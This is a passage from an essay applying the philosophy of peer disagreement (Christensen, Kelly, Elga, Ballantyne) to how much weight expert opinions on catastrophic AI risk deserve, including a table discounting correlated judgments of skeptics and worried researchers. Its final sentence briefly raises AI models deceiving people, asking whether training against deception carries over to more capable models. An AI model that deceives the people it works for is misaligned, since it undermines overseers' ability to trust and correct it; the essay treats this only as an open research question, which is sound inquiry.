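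Independence allows people to use facts about how opinions were formed. In a variation on the restaurant case, Christensen works the bill out on paper, checks it, and repeats it several times on a reliable calculator, getting $43 every time. His friend, who seems to have been just as careful, announces $45. He may stay confident in his answer. Two people using such a reliable method would almost never disagree, so one of them must be joking, drunk or badly confused, and he can rule these things out more easily for himself than for her. This reasoning doesn't depend on which answer he got, so he could have worked it out before seeing the bill.

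The critics can apply the same test. They should be able to state the culture story before learning which side practitioners took, for example like this:

Machine learning researchers learned from similar courses which questions to take seriously. They get little feedback on whether their views about catastrophic AI risk are correct, gain nothing professionally by dissenting, and often work for companies with a stake in the answer. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests.

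This argument does not assume that the risk is large, so a skeptic could accept all of it. The conclusion would be the same if the group had unanimously predicted catastrophe. The critics would still need evidence for each claim, and the evidence is uneven. For instance, existing surveys show no clear difference between company staff and academics.

Ballantyne adds that critics must check whether anything counteracts the bias they allege, a step they often forget. In an example he takes from Christensen, a man at a school music contest prefers Aksel's performance to Kirsten's. Learning that he is Aksel's father gives us a good reason to discount his opinion, but that reason is much weaker if he is also a professional judge whose training helps him avoid favouring his own students. A critic of machine learning practitioners should make the same check. Technical knowledge alone may not counteract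 their bias, since knowing how a model works doesn't remove an interest in its success. A habit of publishing results that embarrass one's employer probably would, at least in part.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that Independence makes people throw away evidence. Suppose the evidence on some question supports a probability of 20 per cent. One person correctly arrives at 20 and an equally reliable person arrives at 80. If each gives the other's view equal weight, both move to 50, even though the evidence supports 20. Christensen replies that the original evidence still counts. It gave the person who said 80 a further reason to lower his estimate, which he missed, so the two are not equally rational even when they end up at the same figure.

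Christensen also considers a third person who studies the same evidence for herself. If she judges it correctly, she starts at 20 per cent. She then learns that one of the other two agrees with her and the other doesn't, so she should end up somewhere below 50 per cent. Kelly and Christensen agree about her, though they disagree about the person who said 20. An outsider who can follow the arguments about AI is in this third position, so she needn't settle halfway between practitioners and their critics before looking at the evidence.

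The cultural explanation also affects practitioners and outsiders differently. Christensen imagines a trial of a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. If there is a 50 per cent chance that he took it, he should be much less sure of his own solution to a problem. Someone else who solves the same problem has no reason to care whether Christensen took the drug. Similarly, a practitioner who learns that her training may have distorted her judgment has a reason to recheck it. An outsider who relies on her opinion should trust it less, but one who can check her argument step by step can ignore where she trained.

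### The same discount for people who are worried

People who are worried about catastrophic risk may depend on shared sources too. Many have read the same few books, know one another, and rely on a small number of funders. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from a single fellowship. Neither side is well placed to notice this about itself. Ballantyne describes research showing that people find much more bias in others than in themselves, partly because they look for their own by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal it. Disagreement widens the gap. In one experiment, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq thought him more biased by self-interest than students who supported it did. Worried people are therefore likely to be convinced by explanations that attribute skepticism to culture, and skeptics by explanations that attribute warnings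 of doom to marketing, whether or not either explanation is true.

Suppose 60 people are skeptical and 40 are worried, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each group and zero between the groups. By the earlier formula, which gives only rough weights here, the skeptical group is equivalent to about 8.7 independent judgments and the worried group to about 8.2.

| Who gets the discount | Skeptical | Worried | Worried share of the total |
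|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Skeptics only | 8.7 | 40 | 82% |
| Worried only | 60 | 8.2 | 12% |
| Both | 8.7 | 8.2 | 48% |

Discounting only one side can make the same hundred people count as a large majority for the other. If we discount both sides, the count is almost even and hardly helps decide the question. Opinions may really be more correlated within one group than the other, but anyone who discounts one side more needs evidence for doing so that doesn't assume that side is wrong.

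The discount also gives more weight to a bystander's own examination of the arguments. Elga discusses the complaint that if we give equal weight to everyone as reliable as ourselves, and 99 such people have considered a question, our own careful thought counts for only a hundredth of the total and we might as well take a poll. But the hundred people in the table amount to about 17 independent judgments, so a bystander who is as good a judge as they are, and who doesn't share their sources, would count for about an eighteenth of the total. She could begin with claims she can assess without knowing who makes them, such as whether organisations will hand important decisions to AI systems before those systems have proved reliable, or whether training that reduces deception in one model still works on a more capable one.
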